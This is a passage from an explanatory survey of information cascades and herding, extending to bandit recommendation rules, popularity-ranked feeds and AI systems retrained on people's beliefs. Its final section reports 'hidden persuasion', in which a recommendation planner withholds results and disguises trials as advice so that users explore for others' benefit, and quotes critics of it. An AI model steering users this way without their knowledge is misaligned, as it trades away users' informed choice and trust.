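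If the only choices are all or none, the first farmer follows his signal and expects a loss of 0.3, his chance of being wrong. If he can also plant half, that choice has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever his signal, so he plants half. His choice reveals nothing about his signal, so the second farmer is in the same position, and everyone plants half forever.

If each farmer can plant the seed on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of his land, a signal in its favour leads the first farmer to plant three quarters, and his neighbours can infer his signal from that choice. The farmers keep revealing their signals until one side is four signals ahead.

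| Number of choices | Lead in signals when copying starts | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.18 |

The error is the square root of the average squared distance between the share the crowd settles on and the right share. Bikhchandani and colleagues, whose example this is, note that weak signals call for a much finer range of choices. If signals are only 51 percent accurate, going from three choices to 49 brings no improvement, because the 49 choices are just over two percentage points apart and one signal moves a farmer's belief by only one point.

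### Who sees whom

Hiding the early choices improves the outcome in the basic model as well as in Banerjee's. If the first 25 customers in a line of 10,000 choose without seeing one another and everyone else then sees all 25 choices, the expected number of people at the worse restaurant falls from about 2,500 to under 200. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls such early choosers guinea pigs. He studies the strategy for a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and for a firm selling a product, and links it to firms' promotional activity.

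The independent choosers need not come first. In *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018), each person ignores the crowd and follows their own signal with a probability that depends on their place in line. Nobody can tell who is doing so, but everyone knows the probabilities. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, 70 percent of these people depart from a wrong cascade and only 30 percent from a correct one, so later people can judge whether a cascade is correct by how often others depart from it.

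Independent choosers also make mistakes, so they should become rarer as the line grows, but not so fast that a wrong cascade could outlast the last of them. Peres and colleagues proved that the best probability of person number t choosing independently is a constant divided by t. For signals of accuracy 0.7 the constant is about 24, so the first 24 people all choose independently, and person number 1,000 does so with a probability of 2.4 percent. The chance of a wrong choice then falls to about 7/t, which is 0.7 percent for person number 1,000, compared with at least 15 percent in an ordinary cascade. A line of 10,000 has about 170 independent choosers, and a line of a million has about 280.

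Conversation can also prevent permanent lock-in if people ask the right question. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that wrong cascades can still last forever when each person learns the private signal of the person just ahead. But Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian proved in *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) that a single yes-or-no question to that person can be enough for the line to learn the truth. In a cascade on A, people ask whether some fixed number of signals for A have occurred in a row, and each passes the answer on. Such a streak is less likely if B is better, so if enough time passes without one, someone has reason to choose B. The scheme relies on goodwill, because many people gain nothing from asking and do it only for those behind them.

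Showing people only part of the record can also make matters worse. Suppose each person sees the choice of one randomly selected predecessor. Once that choice is a better guide than a private signal, everyone copies it, so each new choice is exactly as accurate as the one it copies and accuracy stops improving. Popularity counts also leave out information, since they usually show how many people took an option but not how many looked at it and left. According to work that Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise, if people see only the number of adopters and have no idea how many people came before them, a crowd can lock into adopting a product but never into rejecting it. A large population always ends up adopting the product, whether it is good or bad.

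To learn from other people's choices, people also need to know their tastes. A vegetarian learns something different from another vegetarian's choice of restaurant than from a meat-eater's. Smith and Sørensen showed that if tastes differ and people don't know one another's, learning can stall at a point where the history of choices is not decisive for anyone and people with the same taste keep splitting between the options. In the simplest case, half the population wants the opposite of what the other half wants. The first choice is then equally likely to be A or B whatever the truth, and nobody learns anything from earlier choices. But if private tastes vary over a wide enough continuous range, some people are always close enough to indifference for their signals to determine their choices, and those choices keep adding information.

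Brandl and colleagues proved that if strong signals are too rare for the expected number of mistakes to be finite (α of 1 or more), a planner cannot make it finite by controlling what people see of earlier choices. Precise information about the crowd leads people to ignore their own signals, and vague information leads them to make more mistakes. The limit arises because people are free to do what is best for themselves. A planner who could dictate how each person used their signal could make the expected number of mistakes finite. Paying people to go against the crowd also works, but the planner must be ready to offer substantial sums to infinitely many people, although the amount actually paid out can be arbitrarily small. Disclosure can still reduce mistakes in a finite crowd, as the guinea pigs do.

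### When information costs something

So far, signals have been free. If they have any price, however small, learning in the basic model stops after the first customer. She buys a signal, provided it is cheap enough, and follows it. If the second customer bought one, it would either agree with her choice or exactly cancel it, and in both cases he could do no better than copy her. So he doesn't buy one, and neither does anyone after him. Everyone's choice then depends on her signal, which is right 70 percent of the time.

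Lock-in can still be permanent with unbounded signals if people have to pay for them. In the unbounded example, a signal raises a person's chance of choosing correctly by the square of the remaining doubt. When the social belief reaches 90 percent, the doubt is 0.1, so a signal adds one percentage point. If a signal costs more than 1 percent of what the right choice is worth, nobody buys one from then on. Four matching choices are enough to bring the belief that high, and as many as one crowd in ten could then be wrong permanently. Bikhchandani and colleagues find the same pattern across several models. Learning continues only if some people can always get information at almost no cost.

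If seeing other people's choices has a cost, early customers rely on their own signals, because there are too few earlier choices to justify the cost. Their choices are then more informative to later customers who do look. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a small cost of observation can leave the group better off than free observation, while too high a cost prevents anyone from learning from others.

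### When prices respond

Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that the simplest kind of cascade cannot occur in a competitive market, because the price of a share rises when people buy it, whereas a meal at restaurant A costs the same however many people are queuing for it. Bikhchandani and colleagues set out the argument in their survey.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either one dollar or nothing. Half the traders have a private signal that is 70 percent accurate. The other half trade for unrelated reasons and buy, sell or do nothing with equal probability. A dealer sets prices to break even on average. If earlier trades imply an 80 percent chance that the share is worth a dollar, the dealer will sell it at about 87 cents and buy it at about 71 cents. A trader with a good signal values it at 90 cents and buys. A trader with a bad signal values it at 63 cents and sells. Because both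 act on their signals, each trade is informative and the price moves towards the true value. If the price were fixed at 50 cents, both informed traders would buy and their trades would reveal nothing about their signals.

Some sellers do have to fix a price. In the United States, a company selling shares to the public for the first time must offer them all at one price, and a few early refusals can lead everyone else to refuse. A model by Ivo Welch, who co-wrote the 1992 cascade paper, shows why such a company may choose a price low enough that even investors with bad signals buy.

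Some kinds of herding can occur even when prices respond to trades. If trading costs money, trade can stop once a private signal is worth less than the cost. Cascades can also return if traders value the asset differently for personal reasons. When traders are uncertain about more than whether the outcome is good or bad, one who would have sold a share at the start may buy it after a run of purchases. Bikhchandani and colleagues report an analysis of New York Stock Exchange data that found evidence of this last kind of herding.

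### Counting the same evidence many times

People may also misunderstand what a crowd knows. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study people who treat each earlier choice as if it came only from the chooser's own signal, forgetting that earlier choosers were also watching others.

With two restaurants, this mistake doesn't change anybody's choice. A naive customer who sees ten people at A goes to A, as a rational one does. But she puts the odds that A is better at about 4,800 to 1, when the evidence supports about 3 to 1. A report in favour of B that was right 95 percent of the time would persuade rational customers to switch to B, but she would still choose A.

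Eyster and Rabin assume that signals are unbounded and that each choice fully reveals the person's belief. Rational people always learn the truth under these conditions, but the people in their model can fail to. The first two make no mistake. The third adds the first two choices together, which counts the first person's signal twice because the second choice already includes it. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. If the first few signals are misleading, all the later ones may be too weak to make up for it.

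Eyster and Rabin simulated this with the densities of the unbounded example. By the tenth person, naive people had put the chance of the true answer at 5 percent or less in 11 percent of the simulations, compared with 0.2 percent for rational people. Eyster and Rabin also proved that naive people always end up certain of an answer, right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in that proof and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

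Rational people cannot often be this confident and wrong. If the two options start out equally likely to be right, the probability that a rational person is at least 99 percent sure of the wrong one is at most 1 in 99, however the signals and choices are arranged. The rational model therefore cannot explain a society that is often certain of falsehoods, but naive herding can. Naive people can even end up worse off by watching others, which never happens to rational people on average. If large errors are much worse than small ones, a naive person would do better to ignore everyone and always pick the middle option.

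Eyster and Rabin describe their assumption as an extreme case. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a less extreme model in which some people can see the crowd's choices and others can't, and people may misjudge the proportion of each. Those who can see the crowd learn the truth if their estimate is roughly correct. If they greatly underestimate how many others are copying, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they never stop changing their minds, because they dismiss any agreement as copying.

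### Mistakes that help the group

Errors that push people towards their own signals can make the group more accurate, as the second customer's slight overconfidence did in the basic model. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) examines people who judge their own signals correctly but underestimate the accuracy of other people's. If this condescension is mild, they learn faster than people who make no mistake.

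The reason is how often somebody breaks a herd. People who underrate one another gain confidence more slowly as a run of matching choices grows, so they keep acting on fairly strong signals of their own. This makes wrong herds break sooner, but it also makes correct herds more fragile. In the table, signals have α = 1, as in the unbounded example, and the α that people attribute to others varies. An attributed α above 1 means that people think strong signals are rarer among others than they are.

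| α that people attribute to others | Chance that person n breaks a wrong herd, in proportion to | Chance that person n breaks a correct herd, in proportion to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overrating others) | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | A wrong herd can last forever |
| 1 (correct) | 1/n | 1/n² | The crowd ends up right, but expected mistakes are infinite |
| 1.5 (mildly underrating) | 1/n^0.67 | 1/n^1.33 | The crowd ends up right, and expected mistakes are finite |
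| 2.5 (strongly underrating) | 1/n^0.4 | 1/n^0.8 | No herd lasts |

A herd is bound to break if each successive person's chance of breaking it adds up to infinity over the sequence, which happens when the chances shrink no faster than 1/n. Ideally, wrong herds would be bound to break and correct ones would not. Arieli and colleagues proved that the expected number of mistakes is finite whenever people overstate the α of others by more than 0 and less than 1, however rare strong signals really are. Later people get the benefit, while each person who overstates α does a little worse than they would by judging the others correctly.

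This result and naive herding concern different errors, and a person can make both at once. Someone may give too little weight to other people's choices overall and still give far too much to the earliest ones, because the signals behind those choices also influence the later ones. Eyster and Rabin think the second error matters more for where the crowd ends up. If they are right, an experiment that measures only how much weight people give to their own signals will miss the more damaging error.

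### Do real signals have a limit?

Permanent error depends on bounded signals, and there is a case that real signals are bounded. People often learn things in crude forms, such as a friend's "yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing, or a course grade from A to F. But occasionally someone, like the kitchen worker, does have an overwhelming signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues regard the choice between assuming bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience, because no data could distinguish a world in which overwhelming signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur.

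In practice, the strength of the signals people commonly receive matters far more than whether signals are bounded. If signals are bounded but the strongest can make a person 99 percent sure, a rational crowd settles on the wrong option at most about one time in 99. Normally distributed signals that are right 55 percent of the time are unbounded, yet after 10,000 matching choices a crowd relying on them is still wrong about one time in four. If getting a signal takes even a little money or effort, the remaining difference between bounded and unbounded signals disappears, because people stop seeking information long before anyone is certain.

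## Models of algorithms that learn from choices they have shaped

Researchers have modelled three systems that both learn from people and influence them: a rule that picks the option with the best average, a news feed that favours popular stories, and an AI system that learns from what people believe. In each model, a group can get stuck on the wrong answer for reasons other than an information cascade.

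### The option that nobody tries again

In the song example from the opening section, 60 percent of listeners would finish song X and 50 percent would finish song Y. If the platform plays each song to one listener and then always plays the song with the higher completion rate, there is a 20 percent chance that it permanently drops X after those two plays.

The platform can also abandon the better song more slowly. If both listeners give up, which also has a 20 percent probability, both averages are zero and the platform tosses a coin each time until somebody finishes a song. That song is Y with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.30), or 45 percent, and X's average then stays at zero permanently. Altogether, the platform abandons the better song at least 29 percent of the time.

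X's short, unlucky record plays the part of the cascade. Later plays still produce information, but all of it is about Y.

Longer trials help less than one might expect, because X, the better song, can be dropped for good without scoring zero. The platform never plays X again if X scores so badly in its trial that Y's average never falls to the same level. The table gives the approximate chance of this, first when 50 percent of listeners would finish Y and then when 59 percent would.

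| Plays of each song at the start | 60% against 50% | 60% against 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 10% |

In 2023, Banihashem and colleagues proved that the rule can fail even after many trials, and they put a lower limit on how often it does. If the platform starts with N trials of each option, and the gap between the options is smaller than roughly 1/√N, the chance that nobody ever tries the better one again is at least a constant times 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of trials therefore only halves this minimum, and the chances in the right-hand column fall even more slowly. When the gap is larger, the minimum shrinks exponentially with N, because the trials usually reveal the better option. The failures that remain after long trials are therefore mostly those in which each user loses only about a percentage point,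 though the losses continue forever.

The proof combines two independent unlucky events. The better option's average is low when the trials end, and the worse option's average never drops below a slightly higher level afterwards. Neither event is very rare when the two options are close in value.

This can also happen when users don't follow the plain average. Suppose they are optimistic about little-tried options and add a bonus of √(η/n) to the average of an option with n trials, where η measures their optimism. The lower bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially as η rises, but it stays above zero for any fixed η. To remove it, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of users. A standard bandit algorithm called UCB1 increases its bonus this way, but there is no reason to expect a human population to become more optimistic as it grows. Pessimistic users, who subtract such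 an amount instead, fail about as often as users who follow the average.

A minority of optimists can protect everyone else because the results of their trials are public. Once they have tried the better option often enough, the others see its record and follow. In the bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove, the learning phase is up to ten times as long if only a tenth of users are optimistic, but permanent failure is no more likely. Like the independent choosers who can break a wrong cascade in the classic model, these optimists give others new information, but they contribute results rather than opinions.

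The failure also occurs when users reason perfectly. Suppose users apply Bayes' rule, and before any trials they expect 60 percent of listeners to finish Y and 50 percent to finish X. Let D be Y's expected advantage given the results so far, which starts at 0.1. Bayesian beliefs do not rise or fall on average, so the average value of D is still 0.1 when somebody first tries X, or at the end if nobody does. But users try X only when D is zero or below, and D can never exceed 1. The chance that nobody ever tries X is therefore at least 10 percent.

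This argument holds whatever else users believe, even if results for Y tell them something about X. Leaving X untried is not always a mistake, because X may be worse. But if users think X could be excellent however good Y is, leaving it untried is sometimes a mistake, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of users.

### Users who experiment for their own benefit

A person who expects to choose several times has her own reason to experiment. In 2026, Banihashem and colleagues studied users who each make a fixed number of choices, such as several attempts at a prompt for an AI system, and who can see all earlier users' results. Each attempt takes a little effort, and users may stop early. They may care about the sum of their results, the best one or the worst one. However many choices each user gets, users can still permanently abandon the better option, and the expected loss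 grows in proportion to the number of users.

Suppose each user makes three choices, and everyone initially regards all success rates for option X as equally likely. If X fails in all of its first three trials, its expected success rate falls to 20 percent under Bayes' rule. Even if the next user tried X twice and succeeded both times, her estimate would rise only to 43 percent. If her estimate for option Y stays above 50 percent, she would still prefer Y for her last choice, so she has no reason to try X at all. An option with a true success rate of 60 percent has a 6.4 percent chance of failing in all of its first three trials.

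It takes a longer run of failures to discourage users who make more choices, and the proven lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of choices. How the true chance shrinks is an open question. The result also depends on attempts taking effort. If attempts take no effort, users cannot skip them, and each user cares only about her best result, then after one success she has no reason to prefer either option. If she then picks at random, she provides the experiments that later users need.

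The greedy rule also does well when there are very many options and many of them are nearly as good as the best, because bad luck with one then does little harm.

### A feed that favours popular stories

Under the greedy rule, everybody sees the full record, but a news feed shows each user a small selection that depends on what earlier users endorsed. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022, last revised June 2026) models such a feed with users who reason perfectly.

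Users arrive one at a time and want to know which of two claims is true. Each has a private signal, a news story found elsewhere that supports the true claim with probability p. The software shows each user K stories that earlier users posted, and it fills each place in the feed separately. With probability λ, the virality weight, it draws a story in proportion to its popularity score. Otherwise it draws one uniformly at random from all the stories on the platform. The user endorses C of the K stories, which adds one point to the score of each, and posts her own story with a starting score of 1.

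Each user gains from every endorsed story that supports the true claim. She knows how the software works and takes this into account, but she sees only what the stories claim, not their scores or dates. She also does not know how many users came before her.

Dasaratha and He describe the state of the platform by its viral accuracy, x, which is the share of all popularity points that belong to correct stories. Each story in a feed is correct with probability

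s = λx + (1 − λ)p

In the numerical example, p is 0.55, the feed has eight stories and each user endorses three. Unless λ is high, a user does best to endorse the side with more stories in her feed, or the side her own story supports if the feed is split four to four. Each user adds four points, one to her own story and three to the stories she endorses. If M is the probability that she endorses the correct side, the expected share of new points that go to correct stories is (p + 3M)/4. The platform settles at a steady state, where this share equals x.

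| Virality weight λ | Long-run share of points on correct stories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| Just below 0.78 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 87% or 24%, on average 67% |
| 1 | 87% or 26%, on average 70% |

Favouring popular stories helps up to a threshold of about 0.78. A popular story carries the judgments of its endorsers, each of whom had seen her own feed, so a user learns more from it than from a story picked at random. At the threshold, the platform can still reach the informative steady state, in which most of the stories in a feed are correct, but about 31 percent of the time it reaches a misleading one, in which most are wrong. The outcome depends on the luck of the early stories and feeds. Expected accuracy drops abruptly from 86 to 67 percent.

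### Why rational users keep the error going

The misleading steady state at λ = 0.8 corresponds to the cascade, and it sustains itself. Correct stories have 24 percent of the points, so a story in a feed is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.55, or about 30 percent. A user who sees eight such stories endorses the correct side 13 percent of the time. Of the four points she adds, correct stories receive an average of 0.55 from her own post and 0.39 from her endorsements, for a total of 0.94, which is again 24 percent.

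Throughout, 55 percent of the stories on the platform are correct, and new ones keep arriving. The new stories also affect choices, because about one feed in seven is evenly split and the user's own story then determines what she endorses. This would end a cascade, but the misleading steady state persists because the software rarely shows the correct stories once the wrong ones have more points.

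Above the threshold, users know that the platform may have settled on the wrong side, but they cannot tell whether it has. A user who sees five stories on one side and three on the other takes both possible steady states into account and concludes that the majority is right with probability 58 percent. Her own story is right with probability 55 percent, so she follows the majority even when her story disagrees with it. Just below the threshold, where the platform cannot settle on the wrong side, the same feed would make her 94 percent sure. In the misleading steady state, users assign the true claim a probability of 35 percent on average.

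If the software favours popular stories still more strongly, with λ at about 0.86 or higher, some users who see a five-to-three split follow their own story instead of the majority. Expected accuracy then rises slightly, from 65 percent at λ = 0.84 to 70 percent at λ = 1. The platform still went wrong more than 22 percent of the time in every case Dasaratha and He simulated above the threshold.

The threshold falls as feeds get longer, from 0.88 when users see six stories to 0.78 when they see eight and 0.72 when they see ten. Users who see more stories can judge more accurately what is popular, so they follow popularity more consistently, whether it is right or wrong.

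Wrong stories also become hits in the misleading steady state. When λ is 0.8, Dasaratha and He's formula for the distribution of scores implies that, in the long run, more than 2,000 wrong stories collect over 100 points for every correct story that does. In the informative steady state, the correct stories are the hits.

### How sharp the threshold is in practice

The abrupt drop applies to a platform after infinitely many users. At the threshold, a point appears where the pull towards the truth falls to zero. A platform that starts badly drifts up to that point and stalls, because each new user changes the total by less than the last and chance becomes too weak to carry it past. Below the threshold, the pull never reaches zero, so the platform eventually recovers from any bad start.

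It may take a very long time, though. Suppose that correct stories have only 20 percent of the points after the first 1,000 users. The model's equations imply that, on the average path, they reach 50 percent after about 130,000 users if λ is 0.6, but need more than a trillion if λ is 0.76, which is still below the threshold. A real platform just under the threshold would look much like one above it. To avoid lasting errors, an operator would have to keep λ well below the threshold and give up some of the accuracy that popular stories provide.

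Dasaratha and He show that an operator can avoid this trade-off by changing λ over time. The software starts with λ = 0 and shows random stories to a large number of users. Each random story has a 55 percent chance of being correct, so the share of points on correct stories settles near 60 percent and is very unlikely to end up below half. The software then switches to λ = 1, and popularity reinforces the lead that correct stories almost certainly have. In the example, viral accuracy rises to 88 percent, compared with an average of 70 percent if λ is 1 from the start.

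This method sacrifices the accuracy of early users, who endorse the correct side 62 percent of the time, so that later users can do so more than 99 percent of the time. Hiding the first choices in the restaurant line makes the same trade-off. The software doesn't need to judge which claim is true, but somebody has to recognise when a question is new. If a new controversy is handled under the rules of an old one, popularity takes over before independent stories have accumulated.

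### An AI system trained on beliefs

A feed passes on stories that people wrote. An AI system that answers questions combines what many people believe into one output, people adjust their beliefs to it, and developers then train the system on those beliefs. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model this loop. Everyone starts with one private estimate of an unknown number, all equally reliable, and no further evidence ever arrives. People then update by averaging, a rule that economists call DeGroot learning after the statistician Morris DeGroot. If bᵢ(t) is person i's belief in round t and a(t) is the AI's output, then

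bᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average of the beliefs of i's contacts) + βᵢ × a(t)

a(t + 1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of everyone's beliefs)

Here βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI, and the weights in the second line represent how strongly the training data reflect each person. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of retraining. The AI follows current beliefs closely when ρ is low and mostly keeps its previous output when ρ is high.

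Under mild conditions, everyone converges on the same belief, a weighted average of the original estimates. The best possible result is the plain average, and the learning gap is the distance between the two. A group can therefore agree completely and still be wrong because it has given some people's evidence too much weight. This distorted consensus is the model's counterpart to a cascade.

Distortion occurs even without an AI. Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority and one third to a minority, and two people from the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. Members of the majority have more contacts, so more people listen to them, and their estimates get 78 percent of the weight instead of 67 percent.

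The model now includes an AI whose training data represent the two groups exactly in proportion to their size. The table shows the final weight on the majority's estimates, which should be 67 percent.

| Who relies on the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 30% weight | 71% | 68% |
| Minority gives it 90%, majority 5% | 85% | 76% |
| Majority gives it 90%, minority 5% | 53% | 63% |

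The group that uses the AI less gains influence because its members go on listening mainly to each other, while the AI and its heavy users keep absorbing that group's beliefs. With fast retraining, the AI worsens the distortion in both the second and third rows, giving the majority too much weight in the second and too little in the third. Reducing the majority's weight in the training data would improve the second case and harm the third, so no single weighting can correct both.

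Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They look for training weights that reduce the learning gap for every pattern of reliance on the AI and for a wide range of segregation levels between the groups. A range of such weights exists if ρ is above some threshold, but if ρ is below it, no range works, however narrow. Fast retraining can still help in a particular society, as it does in the first row, but a developer who doesn't know who relies on the AI cannot be sure that it will.

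Slow retraining works in this model because the AI's first output is an average of the original estimates, before conversation has distorted them. An AI that hardly changes keeps giving an output close to that average.

Deliberate changes to the training data can also backfire. In this example, if both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority has more than 80 percent of the training weight, the AI always widens the learning gap, and widens it more as segregation grows. The effect of giving the minority more than half the weight varies with segregation. When reliance on the AI is low, this weighting overcorrects if the groups mix freely, helps if segregation is moderate, and harms learning again if segregation is severe. If the groups hardly talk to each other, the AI is almost the only link between them, so the common belief moves towards whatever weights its developers chose.

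### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one AI for everyone with separate aggregators for separate topics, such as local newspapers or specialised AI systems. Each group has first-hand evidence about only one topic. A local aggregator trains only on the group with evidence about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. The researchers prove that local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having none, and that replacing them with one global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic.

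Suppose that, in the society of the last example, only the minority knows about a topic whose true value is 1, and the majority starts with a belief of 0. Without an aggregator, the common belief ends up at 0.22. With a local aggregator, to which the minority gives half its weight and the majority a fifth, the common belief reaches 0.80 if ρ is 0.5. With a global AI that people rely on equally heavily, and whose training weights are proportional to group size, it reaches only 0.25.

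Much of this difference comes from how the model treats ignorance. People who know nothing start with a belief of 0, and their contacts average it in as though it were evidence. Somebody who understood that the majority had no information would ignore its opinion. The local aggregator ignores it on everyone's behalf, because its designer has already chosen which group it learns from. "Global" means that the AI uses one set of training weights for all topics, so the theorem would not cover a large system that learned to weight sources differently by subject.

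Retraining speed is also less important in some related models. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, track the size of people's errors instead of their beliefs. In each round, people pass errors to one another, sharing multiplies them by a factor g, and people catch a fraction δ of them. A fraction μ of what people learn comes from an AI that retrains on the average error in society. Before any filtering of AI content by regulators, it follows from these equations that errors die out only if

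(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)g + μ] < 1

If people catch 20 percent of errors and get 30 percent of their information from the AI, g has to stay below about 1.36. The speed of retraining changes how quickly errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens. Speed is decisive for Acemoglu and colleagues because, in their model, only an AI that changes slowly preserves the original evidence.

### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

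The models differ most in what evidence arrives after the start and in how well people use it.

| Model | What plays the part of the cascade | Evidence after the start | How users reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cascade | Choices that no longer depend on private signals | Keeps arriving, but choices hide it | Perfectly |
| Greedy rule | A short, unlucky record that nobody adds to | Only about the option in use | By averages or by Bayes' rule, with the same result |
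| Popularity-ranked feed | A misleading steady state | Keeps arriving, but the feed shows little of it | Perfectly |
| AI trained on beliefs | A consensus that gives the original evidence the wrong weights | None | By averaging |

The failure of the greedy rule depends little on how people reason and more on users being alike, the results for one option revealing little about the other, and nobody having enough reason to experiment. The proofs also assume that everyone can see the whole record. Banihashem and colleagues call partial records an important open question, even for users who choose only once.

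The misleading steady state can also arise when users reason carefully, and when they simply want to endorse popular stories, whether or not those stories are true. It does depend on users not seeing scores or dates, which might help them judge how the platform reached its current state. Dasaratha and He suggest that users who cared mainly about the accuracy of what later users see might be able to avoid it. The model also assumes that all stories are equally reliable, so nobody ever posts one strong enough to settle the question.

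The advice to retrain slowly depends most heavily on the model's assumptions. Because the model assumes that no new evidence arrives and the truth never changes, an AI loses nothing by keeping its first output. If the truth could change, a slowly retrained AI would preserve an outdated answer, and a developer would have to weigh this against the distortion that fast retraining causes. People who merely average what they hear also fail to notice that the AI is repeating what they and their contacts have already told it, so they double count information, as in naive herding. Bayesian users would give the AI less weight when it had nothing new to add, and the paper suggests as future work a model in which people decide how far to rely on it.

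The errors also differ in how easy they are to undo. A single public signal is enough to break a cascade, however long it has lasted, while the greedy rule needs only a few more trials of the option it dropped. If the platform had abandoned song X after one play, two more listeners who finished it would raise its average to 67 percent, and the rule would switch to X no matter how many plays Y had.

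A misleading feed becomes harder to correct as it ages, because every user adds points to incorrect stories. In the example with λ at 0.8, correct stories must hold more than about 36 percent of all points before the feed starts to favour the truth. Reaching that share takes about 750 extra endorsements of correct stories after 1,000 users, and about 75,000 after 100,000.

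## Recommendation rules that keep people trying new options

When the greedy rule drops song X after an unlucky start, two more listeners can be enough to bring it back. But each of them expects to enjoy Y more, and the benefit of playing X goes to later listeners. Slivkins (2023), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, describes the problem this creates for a benevolent planner, such as a recommendation site run for its users. The planner can make suggestions but cannot force anyone to follow them.

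Some companies pay people to experiment, as Amazon does by giving selected reviewers free products. But Che and Hörner (2015) point out in *Optimal Design for Social Learning* that a platform can hardly check whether a paid reviewer tried a product conscientiously and reported honestly. Most of the theory is therefore about what a planner can achieve through information alone.

### Hiding a trial among honest recommendations

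Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed in 2014 that a planner can persuade people to explore if it knows more than they do. In this setting, as Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz explain in *Economic Recommendation Systems* (2015), the planner sees what every earlier user chose and how it turned out, while each user sees only a recommendation. A user advised to take the less promising option cannot tell whether the planner has learned something bad about the other option or just needs someone to test this one.

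Suppose option A is worth 0.6 or 0 with equal probability, and option B is worth 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Each option is worth the same to everyone, so one trial reveals its value. Users arrive one at a time, know these odds and care only about their own result. The first user takes A because it is worth 0.3 on average, while B is worth 0.25.

If the planner publishes the result, the second user tries B only if A turned out to be worth 0. If A is worth 0.6, nobody ever tries B, even though there is a one in four chance that B is better.

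Now suppose the planner keeps the result to itself and gives the second user a one-word recommendation. It recommends B whenever A is worth 0, and also in a fraction x of the cases in which A is worth 0.6. Following the advice to take B gains the user 0.25 on average if A is worth 0, and costs her 0.35 on average if A is worth 0.6. She does best to follow it if

½ × 0.25 ≥ ½ × x × 0.35

This holds for any x up to 5/7. At exactly 5/7 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she follows the advice. If the planner recommends A, she knows A is worth 0.6 and takes it.

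In the remaining 2/7 of the cases in which A is worth 0.6, the planner does not yet know B's value, but it can send the third user to try it. The third user has reason to follow the recommendation even though it may be a test, because the planner also recommends B when B has already turned out to be worth 1, and this is likely enough to make B the better choice on average. The planner therefore always knows both values after three users, and everyone from the fourth on gets the better option.

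| User | Average value if the planner publishes all results | Average value if it hides trials in its advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.425 | 0.41 |
| Fourth and later | 0.425 | 0.475 |

When A is worth 0.6, later users get 0.7 on average instead of 0.6, because they switch to B in the one case in four where it is worth 1. The second and third users together lose about 0.14, which is less than the next three users gain.

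The method works only if the familiar option could turn out badly enough. If A were worth 0.6 or 0.3, nothing the planner might know about A could make B look better, so no user would follow advice to try B. The same problem arises in an introductory example from Bahar and colleagues. A train takes between one and three hours, and a road takes between zero and six, with an average of three. The road is faster on one day in three, but even the slowest train takes no longer than the road does on average, so a planner could never persuade a traveller to try the road.

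Trials also become rarer when users are strongly confident in the familiar option. If users were 90 percent sure that A was worth 0.6, x could be at most 8 percent for the second user.

When results vary between users, as they do with songs, the planner learns little from a single trial. The planner therefore collects results for the familiar option first, then mixes trials of the unfamiliar one, at a low rate, into recommendations based on the data. Slivkins calls the underlying technique "hidden persuasion".

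### Whether users would follow the advice

At x = 5/7, the planner steers five in twelve of the second users who hear "B" away from an option worth 0.6 given the planner's information. They would choose differently if they had that information. The defence is that following the advice is still their best choice given what they do know, and that on average it leaves them no worse off than having no planner. The second user's 0.30 is what she would get by taking A without advice. But she gets 0.125 less than she would with an honest list of past results, and she gives this up for other people's benefit without being asked.

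She must also trust the planner to keep x at or below 5/7, since she cannot check this from a single recommendation. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, consider this "a lot to take on faith", because she would need detailed knowledge of the algorithm and sophisticated Bayesian reasoning to verify the rule herself. They add that people may dislike recommendations without reasons, or the possibility that the planner has singled them out for a test.

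Bahar and colleagues show that the original scheme also breaks down when users can see one another's choices, even if each sees only what the previous user chose and not how it turned out. In the example, if the second user took A, the third can infer that A is worth 0.6 and that nobody has tried B, so she will refuse to try it. They designed another scheme that works if few people can observe many others. With N users, it succeeds when at most N^β of them can see the choices of more than N^α others and 2α + β is below 1. For a million users, this allows about 250 people to see more than 60 others each. The condition can't be loosened to allow 2α + β to equal 1, because they found a network with that value in which no scheme comes close to the best result.

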